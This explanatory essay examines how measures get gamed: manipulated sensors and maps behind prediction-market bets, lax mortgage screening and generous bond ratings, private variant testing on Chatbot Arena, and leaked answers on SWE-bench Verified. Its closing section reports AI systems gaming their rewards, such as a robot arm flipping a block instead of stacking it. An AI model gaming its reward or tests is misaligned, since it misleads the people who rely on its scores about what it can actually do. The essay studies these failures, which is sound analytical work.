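On 16 July 2026, France's gambling regulator, the ANJ, ordered internet providers to block Polymarket's website on the legal ground that it advertised illegal gambling. The ANJ's *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) also mentions the Paris weather bets, for which it says sensors "may have been hacked", and adds that the case exposed a lack of identity checks on the platforms open to French and European users. Polymarket had blocked trades from France since November 2024, but the ANJ said users were getting around the restriction. The site had about 205,000 French visitors in June 2026.

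Polymarket (2026) responded to the order by arguing that the block cut off people who came for information. It said that most visitors want to know how likely an event is and do not intend to trade. Lellouche (2026), in *En bloquant Polymarket, les autorités françaises censurent une source d'information*, objected that France had blocked a forecasting source that news organisations around the world use. In August, Polymarket announced that it had challenged the block in a French court, according to 24matins' *Polymarket attaque son blocage en France et relance le bras de fer* (2026).

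The argument for prediction markets is that people with money at risk have a reason to look for good information and correct prices that seem wrong. Betting can also help protect a record, because people who would lose money from tampering have a reason to look for it. Prediction-market traders were among those who raised the alarm about the Paris readings, but they couldn't reverse the payouts, so the cheat still got the reward.

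Tampering can also make the forecasts worse. The price of a bet on Myrnohrad estimates what the institute's map will show, so it is useful to outsiders only as long as the map accurately reflects the fighting. Suppose traders believe that in one market out of every hundred, someone falsifies the record to make the unlikely outcome win. They would then be reluctant to sell any long shot for less than about a cent, even if its true chance is one in a thousand. Prices near 50 cents would hardly change, but the market would become a poor guide to rare events.

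Defenders of prediction markets can fairly say that few cases are known. Polymarket and its American rival Kalshi together took nearly $10 billion in bets in a single month of late 2025, according to Responsible Statecraft. The reported bets in the three cases total about $17 million, less than 0.2% of that. But that percentage is a poor measure of how often people tamper with records, because much of the betting is on events such as elections and big sports matches, whose results are hard to falsify. A better measure would be the share of contracts with easily altered sources that someone had tried to corrupt, but good data on that are lacking. Polymarket did not answer when *The Times of Israel* asked whether it knew of incidents similar to Fabian's.

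Such incidents would be hard to count even with the platforms' help. Some Polymarket users suspect another of the institute's edits, made on 29 October 2025, just before a bet settled, which showed Russia holding a railway in the city of Kupiansk. Two rival maps showed no such advance. Someone may have altered the map for money, or the three groups of analysts may only have disagreed about a confusing battle.

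### American rules at the end of 2026

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, treats these bets as "event contracts". Cleary Gottlieb's *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don't Predict (and Those Who Do)* explains that exchanges registered with the CFTC may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation" and must be able to monitor trading and prevent abuse. In March 2026 the CFTC told exchanges that they were the front-line regulators for this requirement, according to Traders Union's *CFTC proposes rule framework for prediction markets*. In June, Kalshi began checking where people work before letting them trade in sensitive markets. This could stop a mapmaker from betting on their own map, but they could still tell a friend how to bet.

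On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a rule on contracts that involve war, terrorism, assassination, gaming or unlawful conduct. It replaces the agency's 2024 proposal to ban all such contracts. Under the new rule, a contract involves one of these activities only if something that happens in the activity determines the payout, according to Gayed's *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026). The agency can then prohibit the contract if it finds it to be against the public interest. It weighs benefits such as better price information against the risks of manipulation and insider trading, according to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026). A review must begin within 10 days of listing and can last 90 days. The rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication.

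The agency is also paying more attention to how easily one person can control an outcome. Manatt's *CFTC Defines the Rules of the Road for Prediction Markets* reports that the agency's June proposal treated a bet on whether a star player gets injured as more open to manipulation than a bet on who wins the World Cup. The same reasoning applies to records. One person with a hairdryer may be able to change a single sensor's highest reading for a day, but not the average temperature of France for a month.

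The bets on Myrnohrad and the Iranian strike would probably qualify for the new review, since events in a war decided both. Weather is not on the list, so the general ban on easily manipulated contracts would have to cover the Paris contracts. From 29 January 2027, another new rule will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities, according to *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026). That could help investigators trace someone who deletes an account after a suspicious win, though not in the Paris case, where the bettor used Polymarket's overseas exchange, which American regulators do not oversee.

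## Credit scores and bond ratings in mortgage lending

A measure can mislead people even when every reading is accurate, unlike the false reading that decided the Paris weather bets. In American mortgage lending before 2008, lenders sold many of their loans to investors who judged the borrowers largely by credit scores. As lenders sold more loans, they had less reason to check anything the scores left out, and loans to borrowers with a given score became riskier.

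### From the borrower to the investor

A mortgage lender could look up an applicant's FICO score, which credit bureaus calculate using software from the Fair Isaac Corporation. The score ranks people by their risk of credit trouble, from a missed payment to bankruptcy, over the next two years. Most scores fall between 500 and 800, and a higher score means lower risk. The score reflects credit history but not income or assets. The lender also knew the loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan as a percentage of the home's value.

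A loan officer who took the time could learn more, such as that the applicant's job was at risk or that the appraiser had overstated the value of the house. Economists call this soft information because an outsider can't easily verify it, unlike hard information such as scores and ratios.

Lenders sold loans to investment banks, which pooled them and sold bonds backed by the borrowers' payments, a process called securitisation. The bonds came in layers called tranches. Losses fell on the lowest tranche first and reached the top one only after wiping out those below. Rating agencies such as S&P and Moody's graded each tranche, with AAA as the safest grade.

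| Participant | Main information about the borrowers |
|---|---|
| Lender | Scores, ratios, documents and anything a loan officer found out |
| Investment bank | Scores, ratios and loan terms, plus checks by outside reviewers |
| Rating agency | Data on the pool, which it fed into a statistical model |
| Investor | The rating and summary data on the pool |
| Bank regulator | Ratings or default models, used to set how much capital a bank needed |

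*Ten Years of Evidence* (Griffin, 2020), a review of research on the crisis, reports that pension funds, insurers and other typical AAA investors relied mainly on the rating when they bought and never saw the outside reviewers' findings. About 85% of these mortgage securities were initially rated AAA. Few corporate bonds get that rating, and those that do have had about a one in 1,000 chance of defaulting within five years.

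### Why a lender stops checking

Suppose 100 applicants have the same score and the same loan-to-value ratio. Eighty have secure jobs, and 5% of them will default. The other twenty have insecure jobs, and half of them will default. A lender who finds out about the jobs and turns the twenty away makes 80 loans, of which four default. A lender who doesn't ask makes 100 loans, of which 14 default, even though every score is correct in both cases.

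Suppose that checking all the applicants costs $100,000 and that lending to the risky twenty would lose $500,000. A lender who keeps every loan should check, but one who sells most of them, without knowing in advance which it will keep, would avoid only its share of the loss by checking.

| Share of loans sold | Loss the lender avoids by checking | Cost of checking | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
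| 0% | $500,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
| 30% | $350,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
| 80% | $100,000 | $100,000 | Break-even |
| 85% | $75,000 | $100,000 | No |

The second and last rows use real market shares. Lenders securitised about 30% of new subprime loans (loans to borrowers with poor credit records) in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) prove a general version of this result in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*. Above some level of securitisation, a lender can do best by relying on hard information alone. Promising investors to keep checking wouldn't help, because investors can't verify the promise and the lender would profit by breaking it.

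This is gaming only in a broad sense, because the scores stay the same while the borrowers who have them become riskier. An investor who prices loans by score still overpays.

### A default model that stopped working

Rajan, Seru and Vig tested this idea with a database that covered over 90% of securitised subprime loans by 2006. Using loans issued from 1997 to 2000, when lenders still kept most subprime loans, they fitted a standard statistical model of a borrower's chance of defaulting within two years. The model used the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate and other loan terms, with separate estimates for borrowers who had fully documented their income and assets and those who had not. They then applied the model unchanged to loans issued from 2001 to 2006.

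The model predicted too few defaults in every year, and the error tended to grow as securitisation spread. It predicted that about 6.1% of loans issued in 2004 would default, but 13.9% did. The errors were larger for borrowers with low scores and high loan-to-value ratios, for whom soft information should matter most. From 2003 onwards, the errors were also larger for loans with little documentation.

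Falling house prices are a rival explanation for the errors, since a borrower in trouble can't repay by selling a house worth less than the loan. They can't explain the errors on loans issued up to 2004, because national house prices were higher two years later than when those loans were issued. For 2005 and 2006, the researchers refitted the model each year with all the earlier loans. They then added the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after the loan, which no forecaster could have known. The table gives the average shortfall in predicted defaults, in percentage points.

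| Year of loan | Fitted on 1997–2000 | Refitted each year | Refitted, with future house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

Rajan and colleagues say that roughly half the error remains after adjusting for house prices, which is a fair average of the last two columns. Only about a quarter of the original error for 2006 remains. But the refitted model also uses data from loans made after lenders had relaxed their checks, so securitisation may still account for some of the error that refitting removes.

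As a further check, they predicted defaults on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000 using only data from earlier loans. Securitisation had changed little by then, and the average error was close to zero.

Interest rates give more direct evidence that lenders were ignoring soft information. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios together explained about 3% of the variation in rates on new loans in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006. Rates for borrowers with the same score also moved closer together, especially at low scores. If lenders had knowingly accepted riskier borrowers because money was cheap, they should have charged those borrowers more, and rates would have spread out. The published version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), adds that the interest rate itself became a worse predictor of default.

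The Bank of England's money equations, which also relied on data from before the banks changed their behaviour, failed in a similar way. In mortgage lending, more historical data can make this problem worse, because most of it comes from the period when lenders checked. Gamba and Hennessy, who study borrowers altering their own data in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, describe the lenders' behaviour as a related variation on Goodhart's law.

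In the theoretical model, investors expect lenders to stop checking borrowers, so they pay less for the loans. The rating agencies seem to have been slower to adjust. If they had foreseen the extra defaults, they should have required a thicker cushion of lower tranches beneath the AAA tranche in the worst pools, but the cushion's size was at best weakly related to the error in predicted defaults. In November 2007, after the market had begun to collapse, S&P raised its predicted defaults on loans with no documentation by about 60%.

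*Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020) makes it harder to blame securitisation for the whole failure. The study used millions of mortgages issued between 2004 and 2016, including loans that lenders kept. It found that default models also performed badly after 2008, when private securitisation had almost vanished, and that machine-learning methods did not solve the problem. Kiefer and Mayock attribute this to changes in the economy and in what borrowers expect from it. A model's failure in a new period is therefore weak evidence about lenders' incentives. Better evidence against the lenders is which loans the model got wrong and the narrowing of interest rates.

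### The dispute over a score of 620

Comparing loans made at the same time avoids many of these problems. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007) compared borrowers with scores just above and just below 620. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, had advised caution below that score. The researchers argued that private investors adopted the same cutoff, so lenders could sell a loan more easily if the borrower's score was 621 than if it was 619. The two borrowers should be almost equally risky.

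The data covered more than a million home-purchase loans from 2001 to 2006. Among low-documentation loans, lenders had securitised more than twice as many just above a credit score of 620 as just below it. The loans just above 620 defaulted more often, by 0.5 to 1 percentage points against an average default rate of 5%, although their higher scores should have made them very slightly safer. Fully documented loans had a similar jump in numbers at a score of 600 but no significant difference in defaults, as one would expect if paperwork left less for a loan officer to discover.

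Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, object that the 620 cutoff affected lenders directly. In the 1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac required lenders to examine applicants with scores below 620 more carefully, and the rule spread through the software that lenders used to assess applications. Lenders would therefore have checked applicants above 620 less carefully even if they had planned to keep every loan.

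Bubb and Kaufman also point out that the original study's main data contained only securitised loans, so it could show how many loans were sold but not the chance that a given loan would be sold. Suppose a lender makes 100 loans at a score of 619 and sells 80, then makes 200 at 620 and sells 160. It has sold twice as many loans at 620, but the chance of selling each loan is 80% at both scores. Using data that included unsold loans, they found jumps at 620 in the number of loans and in defaults, but not in the share of loans that lenders sold.

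In reply, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) argued in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* that securitisation had affected how lenders screened low-documentation subprime loans, through both the share of loans sold and the time taken to sell them. In *Mortgage Financing in the Housing Boom and Bust*, Keys, Piskorski and colleagues explain that Bubb and Kaufman had mixed loans from separate markets. Among low-documentation loans intended for private investors, lenders sold a larger share of those with credit scores above 620, and sold them more than a month sooner. One large subprime lender also had more self-employed borrowers just above 620 than just below it, which it recorded in its own files but did not tell investors.

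Bubb and Kaufman (2011) had already answered an earlier version of this reply in *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules*. They found that 18% of the loans in their 2003–2007 sample had moved between private owners and Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, so the markets were not separate. The jump at 620 also persisted after the private market collapsed in 2008. For one lender, the reply's estimates implied that a rise of 1.7 percentage points in the share of loans sold, from a base above 90%, had raised the default rate by 10 points, from a base of about 12%. It is hard to see how such a small change could have had such a large effect.

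The two sides also disagree about the evidence from two state laws against predatory lending, in Georgia and New Jersey. Keys and his co-authors found that the differences at 620 shrank while the laws made loans harder to sell, and returned after the states weakened the laws. Bubb and Kaufman respond that the laws were also meant to prevent defaults directly, and they found no effect of the laws on the share of loans sold.

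The 620 comparison therefore can't show how much securitisation weakened screening, because lenders had another reason to screen differently at that score. But both sides accept that lenders checked less carefully above the cutoff, and both found more defaults there. An investor who assumed that loans at 621 were at least as safe as loans at 619 would have been wrong, whichever explanation is right. Bubb and Kaufman conclude that large buyers could control how carefully lenders screened.

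Other evidence that selling loans weakens screening doesn't depend on the disputed cutoff. Choi and Kim (2020), in *Does Securitization Weaken Screening Incentives?*, measured how long lenders took to process applications. When the private market collapsed at the end of 2007, lenders could no longer easily sell loans above the size limit for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but could still sell smaller ones. They began to spend significantly longer on the large loans than on the small ones, and the gap widened more at banks that had relied heavily on selling loans. Processing time is only a rough measure of care, and lenders may have had other worries about large loans in a crisis.

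### How much of the data was false

Many people in the mortgage business falsified loan information, though the default model could have failed without it. Griffin reports that 48.8% of privately securitised loans had at least one of three kinds of misreporting: an inflated appraisal, a hidden second loan on the same house, or a false claim that the owner would live there. The investment banks often knew. They paid outside reviewers to check loans, then put many of the rejected ones into the pools anyway. Griffin discloses a financial interest in the subject, since he owns a firm that consults on mortgage fraud and another involved in lawsuits against banks. But the banks admitted to much of this conduct in settlements with the US Department of Justice.

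Some of the default model's errors probably come from this misreporting. An inflated appraisal makes the loan-to-value ratio look safer than it is, so a model that uses it will predict too few defaults. Credit scores seem to have been more reliable. Rajan and colleagues reasoned that an artificially raised score should fall soon after the borrower gets the loan. These drops were more common among borrowers with high scores, but the model's worst errors were at low scores. They add that a careful lender could have spotted a doctored score or appraisal, so failing to look was part of the same problem.

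### Two pools with the same rating

Packagers also bought the lower tranches of many mortgage pools, combined them and sold new tranches backed by the combination. These securities are a type of collateralised debt obligation, or CDO. The top tranche could get a AAA rating even though the bonds in the pool had much lower ratings, because it would lose money only if many of those bonds failed together.

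Suppose a CDO holds two $100 million bonds, each with a 10% chance of failing and paying nothing. The junior tranche absorbs the first $100 million of losses, so the senior tranche loses money only if both bonds fail. In Pool A, the bonds depend on separate local economies and fail independently. In Pool B, both depend on house prices in the same region.

| | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither bond fails | 81% | 88% |
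| One bond fails | 18% | 4% |
| Both fail, and the senior tranche loses | 1% | 8% |

Average losses are the same in both pools, but Pool B's senior tranche is eight times as likely to fail as Pool A's. A rating formula that uses only each bond's own risk and assumes the bonds default independently gives both senior tranches a failure chance of 10% × 10%, or 1%, and therefore the same rating.

A packager who knows the formula has a reason to choose Pool B. Bonds that tend to fail together in a slump are usually cheaper, because investors dislike losing money when everything else is doing badly. If Pool B costs $2 million less and its tranches sell for the same price, the packager keeps the difference. The packager can do this without telling the agency anything false. Training an AI system against a known scoring formula can produce similar selection.

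The assumptions behind real CDO ratings made this kind of gaming possible. Griffin cites research that found the rating agencies had assumed an average default correlation of about 0.01 between the mortgage tranches in CDOs, where 0 means no link and 1 means they always default together. In the example, Pool B's correlation is 0.78. He also cites evidence that investment banks gave more business to CDO managers who accepted the worst mortgage tranches.

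### Adjustments beyond the model

An agency can also depart from its own formula. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency had often allowed a larger AAA tranche than its main model supported. If the model supports $700 million of AAA bonds in a $1 billion CDO and the agency allows $800 million, the packager can sell another $100 million at AAA prices.

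Factors that might have justified overruling the model, such as an unusually careful manager, did little to explain the analysts' adjustments. The CDOs for which the model supported the smallest AAA tranches got the largest increases, and the CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. If the adjustments had reflected sound information missing from the model, those CDOs should not have done worse. According to Griffin's review, the AAA tranches would have been rated only BBB without the adjustments.

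Here the rating agency itself changed the result, which is a different fault from choosing assets to suit a formula. The packagers who benefited were the agency's paying customers, and an agency that refused could lose their business to a competitor. Griffin cites research showing that agencies made adjustments to match one another's ratings. A better formula would not have solved this problem, because the agency could still have overruled it.

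### Private ratings for insurers

American insurers also rely on private ratings, which an agency shares only with the issuer and a limited group of investors. Insurance regulators use ratings to help decide how much capital an insurer must hold against a bond, so a generous private rating can save the insurer money. The insurer therefore has less reason to question the rating than a pension fund had with a AAA mortgage bond, even though the insurer will bear the first losses if the bond fails. Its policyholders also depend on the rating but can't see it, and outside researchers would struggle to repeat Griffin and Tang's comparison on unpublished ratings.

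## Chatbot Arena and the public ranking of AI models

Banks that knew how an agency rated mortgage securities could choose the pool of mortgages that would rate best. AI developers can make a similar choice, because a company about to release a model usually has several versions that are about equally good. If it can privately test them all on a public ranking, it can release the one with the highest score.

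The best-known ranking is Chatbot Arena, which researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, helped launch in 2023. A company called Arena, formerly LMArena, now runs it. AI developers are the agents, and Arena is the administrator. The third parties include engineers who use rankings to choose a model and investors who use them to justify valuations (Buntz, 2026, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*). Researchers and officials also use them to judge how fast AI is improving.

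### From votes to a score

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a question, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A simple win rate would flatter a model that mostly faced weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each AI model a score and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two scores. On the scale Arena uses:

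chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

Suppose A scores 1300 and B scores 1200. The exponent is then −0.25, and 10 raised to that power is about 0.56, so A should win 1 ÷ (1 + 0.56), or 64%, of the votes. Arena's software finds the scores that best fit all the votes. It can compare models that have never been paired, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them. If C scores 1100, A should beat it 76% of the time.

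A model with a 30-point lead over another wins only 54% of the votes between them, a difference few users would notice. But many models have similar scores, so gaining 30 points can move a model up several places.

### Private tests and unequal access to data

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that Arena's practices favoured a few large companies. They gathered records of about 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of them worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after one of those models seemed to be getting too few comparisons.

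Arena left private tests out of its public data, so the researchers looked for them on the site. From January to March 2025, they ran 5,864 comparisons in which they asked the models who they were. They attributed 27 private models to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, and found none from academic labs. These attributions are approximate because a model can name the wrong maker. Meta was also probably testing more than usual, since it released its Llama 4 models just after this period.

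Each comparison also gives the developer a real user's question. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received a combined 29.7%. On some days, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of comparisons. The highest daily share for a model from Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3%.

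Old questions are useful because many come up again. About 7% of the questions from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. To estimate how much the data helped, the researchers trained three copies of a small language model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions taken from Arena, using another AI model as the judge.

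| Arena's share of the training data | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not rise, so the researchers concluded that the gain was specific to Arena. This is only weak evidence of gaming, since training on conversations could make a model more helpful in conversation without improving its MMLU score.

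They also found that Arena had almost entirely stopped showing 205 models without announcing it, while its public list of retired models named only 47. Arena had retired or stopped showing about 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones. Retiring a model freezes its record while the questions continue to change. English fell from over 80% of questions in 2023 to about half by January 2025, so Arena would underrate a retired model that was especially good at Russian. In a simulation with four invented models, retiring one halfway through changed the final ranking.

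### Why the best of many scores is too high

Private testing can inflate a score even if every variant is equally good. Each score comes from a limited number of votes, so it depends partly on luck. A single variant's score is as likely to be too low as too high, but if a company tests ten variants and publishes only the highest score, that score will nearly always be too high.

Suppose the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. Let F(x) be the chance that one variant's score is below x. The highest of N scores is below x only if all of them are, which has a chance of F(x)^N. A single score has an 84.1% chance of being less than 15 points too high. The chance that all ten are is 0.841^10, or about 18%, so the highest of ten scores has an 82% chance of being at least 15 points too high.

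Averaging over every possible result gives:

average overstatement = m(N) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the errors, and m(N) is the average of the highest value in N draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For ten variants, m is 1.54, so if σ is 15 points, the best score is on average 1.54 × 15, or 23 points, too high. For 27 variants, m is 2.00 and the average overstatement is 30 points. The overstatement grows slowly because each extra variant is less likely than the one before to beat the best so far.

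More votes reduce the effect of luck. If a model faces opponents of equal strength with well-established scores, and there are no ties, σ is roughly 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, so it is 15 points after about 540 votes. The table shows the average overstatement in points.

| Variants tested | 540 votes each | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
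| 10 | 23 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 30 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 34 | 25 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real leaderboard. They submitted the same Cohere model twice without telling Arena that the copies were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them, a gap that can only be luck. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, though that gap may partly reflect a real difference.

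Most companies test variants whose true scores differ. Suppose those scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and luck adds random error with a standard deviation of 11. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 11²), or about 23, and the best of 27 variants will appear about 46 points better than the average one. True differences account for 400 ÷ 521, or 77%, of the variance, so on average about 35 of those points are real and 11 are luck. Scoring the winner again with new votes would remove only the 11 points due to luck.

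The 35 points could still come from gaming, depending on why voters preferred that variant. A model deserves a higher score if it explains things more clearly, but not if it has only learned to produce the long answers and bulleted lists that voters like, without becoming more useful.

### The version of Llama 4 that Meta ranked

In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 with a high Arena ranking for a model called Maverick. But Arena had ranked an experimental version of Maverick, and Meta released a different one for download. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a provider that tested 27 private variants before making one public, which ranked second.

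In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, Arena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of its comparisons and added the downloadable version to its site. Surge AI, a competitor of Arena, reports that when asked about the time, the experimental version didn't give it and instead replied with bulleted options, bold text and emojis.

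Even a perfectly accurate score for the experimental version would have misled people who downloaded the other one. More votes can't fix this, because they only make the experimental version's score more accurate.

### Arena's reply to the study

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed most of the study's main claims.

| Issue | Singh and colleagues | Arena's reply | Kind of dispute |
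|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from private testing | About 100 points from 10 variants, or 50 from 20 | About 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero | Fact |
| Different scores for identical models | Testing twice can pay | The margins of error overlap | Fact, though both are right |
| Who could test privately | A few preferred companies | Any developer, if Arena has capacity | Fact and fairness |
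| Rules on private testing | Not officially stated | Public since March 2024 | Fact |
| Training on Arena data | Up to 112% better | Only on a fixed test with an AI judge | Fact |
| Open models' share | 8.8% | 40.9%, including open-weight models | Fact, but mostly definitions |
| Showing the best models more often | Gives large companies more data | Gives visitors a better experience | Fairness |

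The formula above gives a gain from private testing of 14 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, close to Arena's estimate. The study gives two different figures for its simulation. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that the simulated gain depended entirely on how much variation the researchers had assumed, and that it mixed luck with real differences between variants. The objection is sound, but Arena's estimate also depends on assuming 3,000 votes per variant. With 1,000 votes, the effect is nearly twice as large.

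Arena had published rules in March 2024 on testing unreleased models. But in its reply, Arena also promised to "explicitly state" that all developers could test several variants, which suggests that the earlier rules had not made this clear. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* accepts the narrower description of the training experiment and says that the 112% gain was on the fixed test.

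The dispute over fairness is harder to settle. LMArena pointed out that large companies submit more models because they make more, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025. But an open invitation to submit models does little to help a developer who hasn't heard of it, or a university lab that can't afford to build 27 variants.

Arena also stressed that it published only the score of the model a company released. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, was disappointed by this answer because the company can see the scores of all the models it tested before deciding which one to release. According to The Decoder, Arena's broader defence was that helping developers match the preferences of millions of people is "a positive thing", but this is true only as far as those preferences are a good guide to usefulness.

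### Arena's policy in late 2026

In September 2025 Arena began labelling a score "preliminary" if the model had first gone through anonymous testing, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. The label stays until the model receives enough new votes after its public release. This rule is stricter than Arena's original plan, which would have applied only to companies that tested more than ten models at once.

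By late October 2026, Arena's official policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also addressed the Llama 4 problem. A company that wants a score listed before the model's public release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until Arena can retest it. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

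Developers can still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw the ones they don't want. Singh and colleagues had asked for a fixed limit on the number of variants and for publication of the discarded scores, but the policy requires neither. Willison wanted a footnote on each top model giving the number of variants its developer had tried and their scores.

New votes remove the luck completely only if Arena discards the old ones. If it combines 3,000 votes from private testing with 3,000 new ones, about half the overstatement remains. Arena can discard old votes, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. Its changelog gives no reason for the change.

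Arena now also sells evaluations to AI developers, including samples of the voting data. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that Arena's annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June. Rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest when they rated the bonds of banks that were their customers. This conflict is a reason to examine Arena's decisions closely, but it doesn't show that a paying customer has received a better rank.

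### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

Tests with fixed questions don't depend on voters' tastes, but the answers can leak. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each comes from a bug report or request in one of 12 public software projects. The AI model gets the description and the old code and has to write a fix. It passes if the new code satisfies tests that the model can't see. Developers soon began quoting their scores on it whenever they released a model.

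In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its own scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other companies to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that many of the tests were faulty. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model had not consistently solved, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. For example, one test failed any solution that lacked a function called "get_annotation", a name that a programmer could only guess. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

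About 82 of the problems, or 16% of the whole set, are faulty. If nobody could solve those from the description alone, the highest score a model could honestly reach would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Any further gains would therefore be weak evidence of programming ability.

OpenAI's second reason was that models had been trained on some of the answers, because the projects are public and developers train models on public code. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. For at least some problems, all three reproduced the original fix or details of the wording. Google's model did so for one problem when given little more than the problem's identification number. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, which would add about 6 percentage points to its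 score. For one of these, its written reasoning mentioned a setting from a later version of the software.

These findings show that models had seen some answers, but not how much this raised each company's score. OpenAI competes with the other developers, although it reported the problem in its own models too. Epoch AI, an independent research group, labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. A company that trains on as much public code as it can find can raise its score unintentionally.

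OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of leaked answers. Such tests have other weaknesses besides leaks. Buntz reports that in April 2026 a Berkeley team showed that it was possible to score between 73% and 100% on eight leading benchmarks for AI agents without solving their tasks.

### Whether the rankings track usefulness

In its original 2024 paper, the Arena team found that visitors' votes agreed well with experts' ratings, according to AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards*. This finding supports the basic method but predates much of the private testing. High overall agreement also doesn't show that voters can distinguish between two leading models whose answers differ mainly in style.

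Surge AI later reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. If that were typical, voters would do no better than a coin toss. However, the company has a commercial interest in the result, and reasonable people can disagree about which of two nearly equal answers is better. Surge's examples of voters rewarding a confident but false answer are more worrying than the percentage, because more votes wouldn't correct a shared preference for such answers.

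Usage offers another check on the rankings. In April 2025 Willison noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, his preferred model, was 20th on Chatbot Arena. That month it was first on OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers switch easily between models and ranks the models by how much text they process. These developers have good reason to choose carefully because their own money and products are at stake. But they also care about price, and much of their work is programming, so the best model for them could be only the 20th best for casual conversation. One large customer could also shift the OpenRouter ranking by changing models.

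Arena's visitors are not typical of all AI users. Singh and colleagues cite a sample of 33,000 conversations that included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. The site also limited questions to 12,000 characters, which ruled out much of the work a law firm, for example, might want done. A large gap in scores is probably still informative for everyday questions, but a buyer choosing between two models 20 points apart would learn more by trying both on their own work.

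In June 2026 Arena launched a ranking of AI agents based partly on what users do, such as whether they download a file or ask the agent to try again. Behaviour can be a better sign of usefulness than a vote, but these measures have faults too. One measure counted how often an agent fixed a mistake after a correction from the user, so an agent that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that got everything right the first time earned none. Arena acknowledged this when it changed the formula in September.

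## AI systems that game their rewards and tests

The companies that tried many variants on Chatbot Arena chose which model to release after seeing the scores. An AI model can also game a measure on its own, even if nobody at the company wants it to. Engineers train many systems with a reward function, a formula that scores a system's behaviour, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If unwanted behaviour also scores well, the system may learn that instead, much as the simulated trader learned to move a benchmark.

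### The robot arm that flipped a block

In a 2017 experiment, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, which seemed a reasonable proxy because stacking the block raises that face. The arm learned to flip the red block upside down instead, which is much easier. If the blocks were the same size, flipping would raise the bottom face about as high as stacking would, so the arm would get about the same reward.

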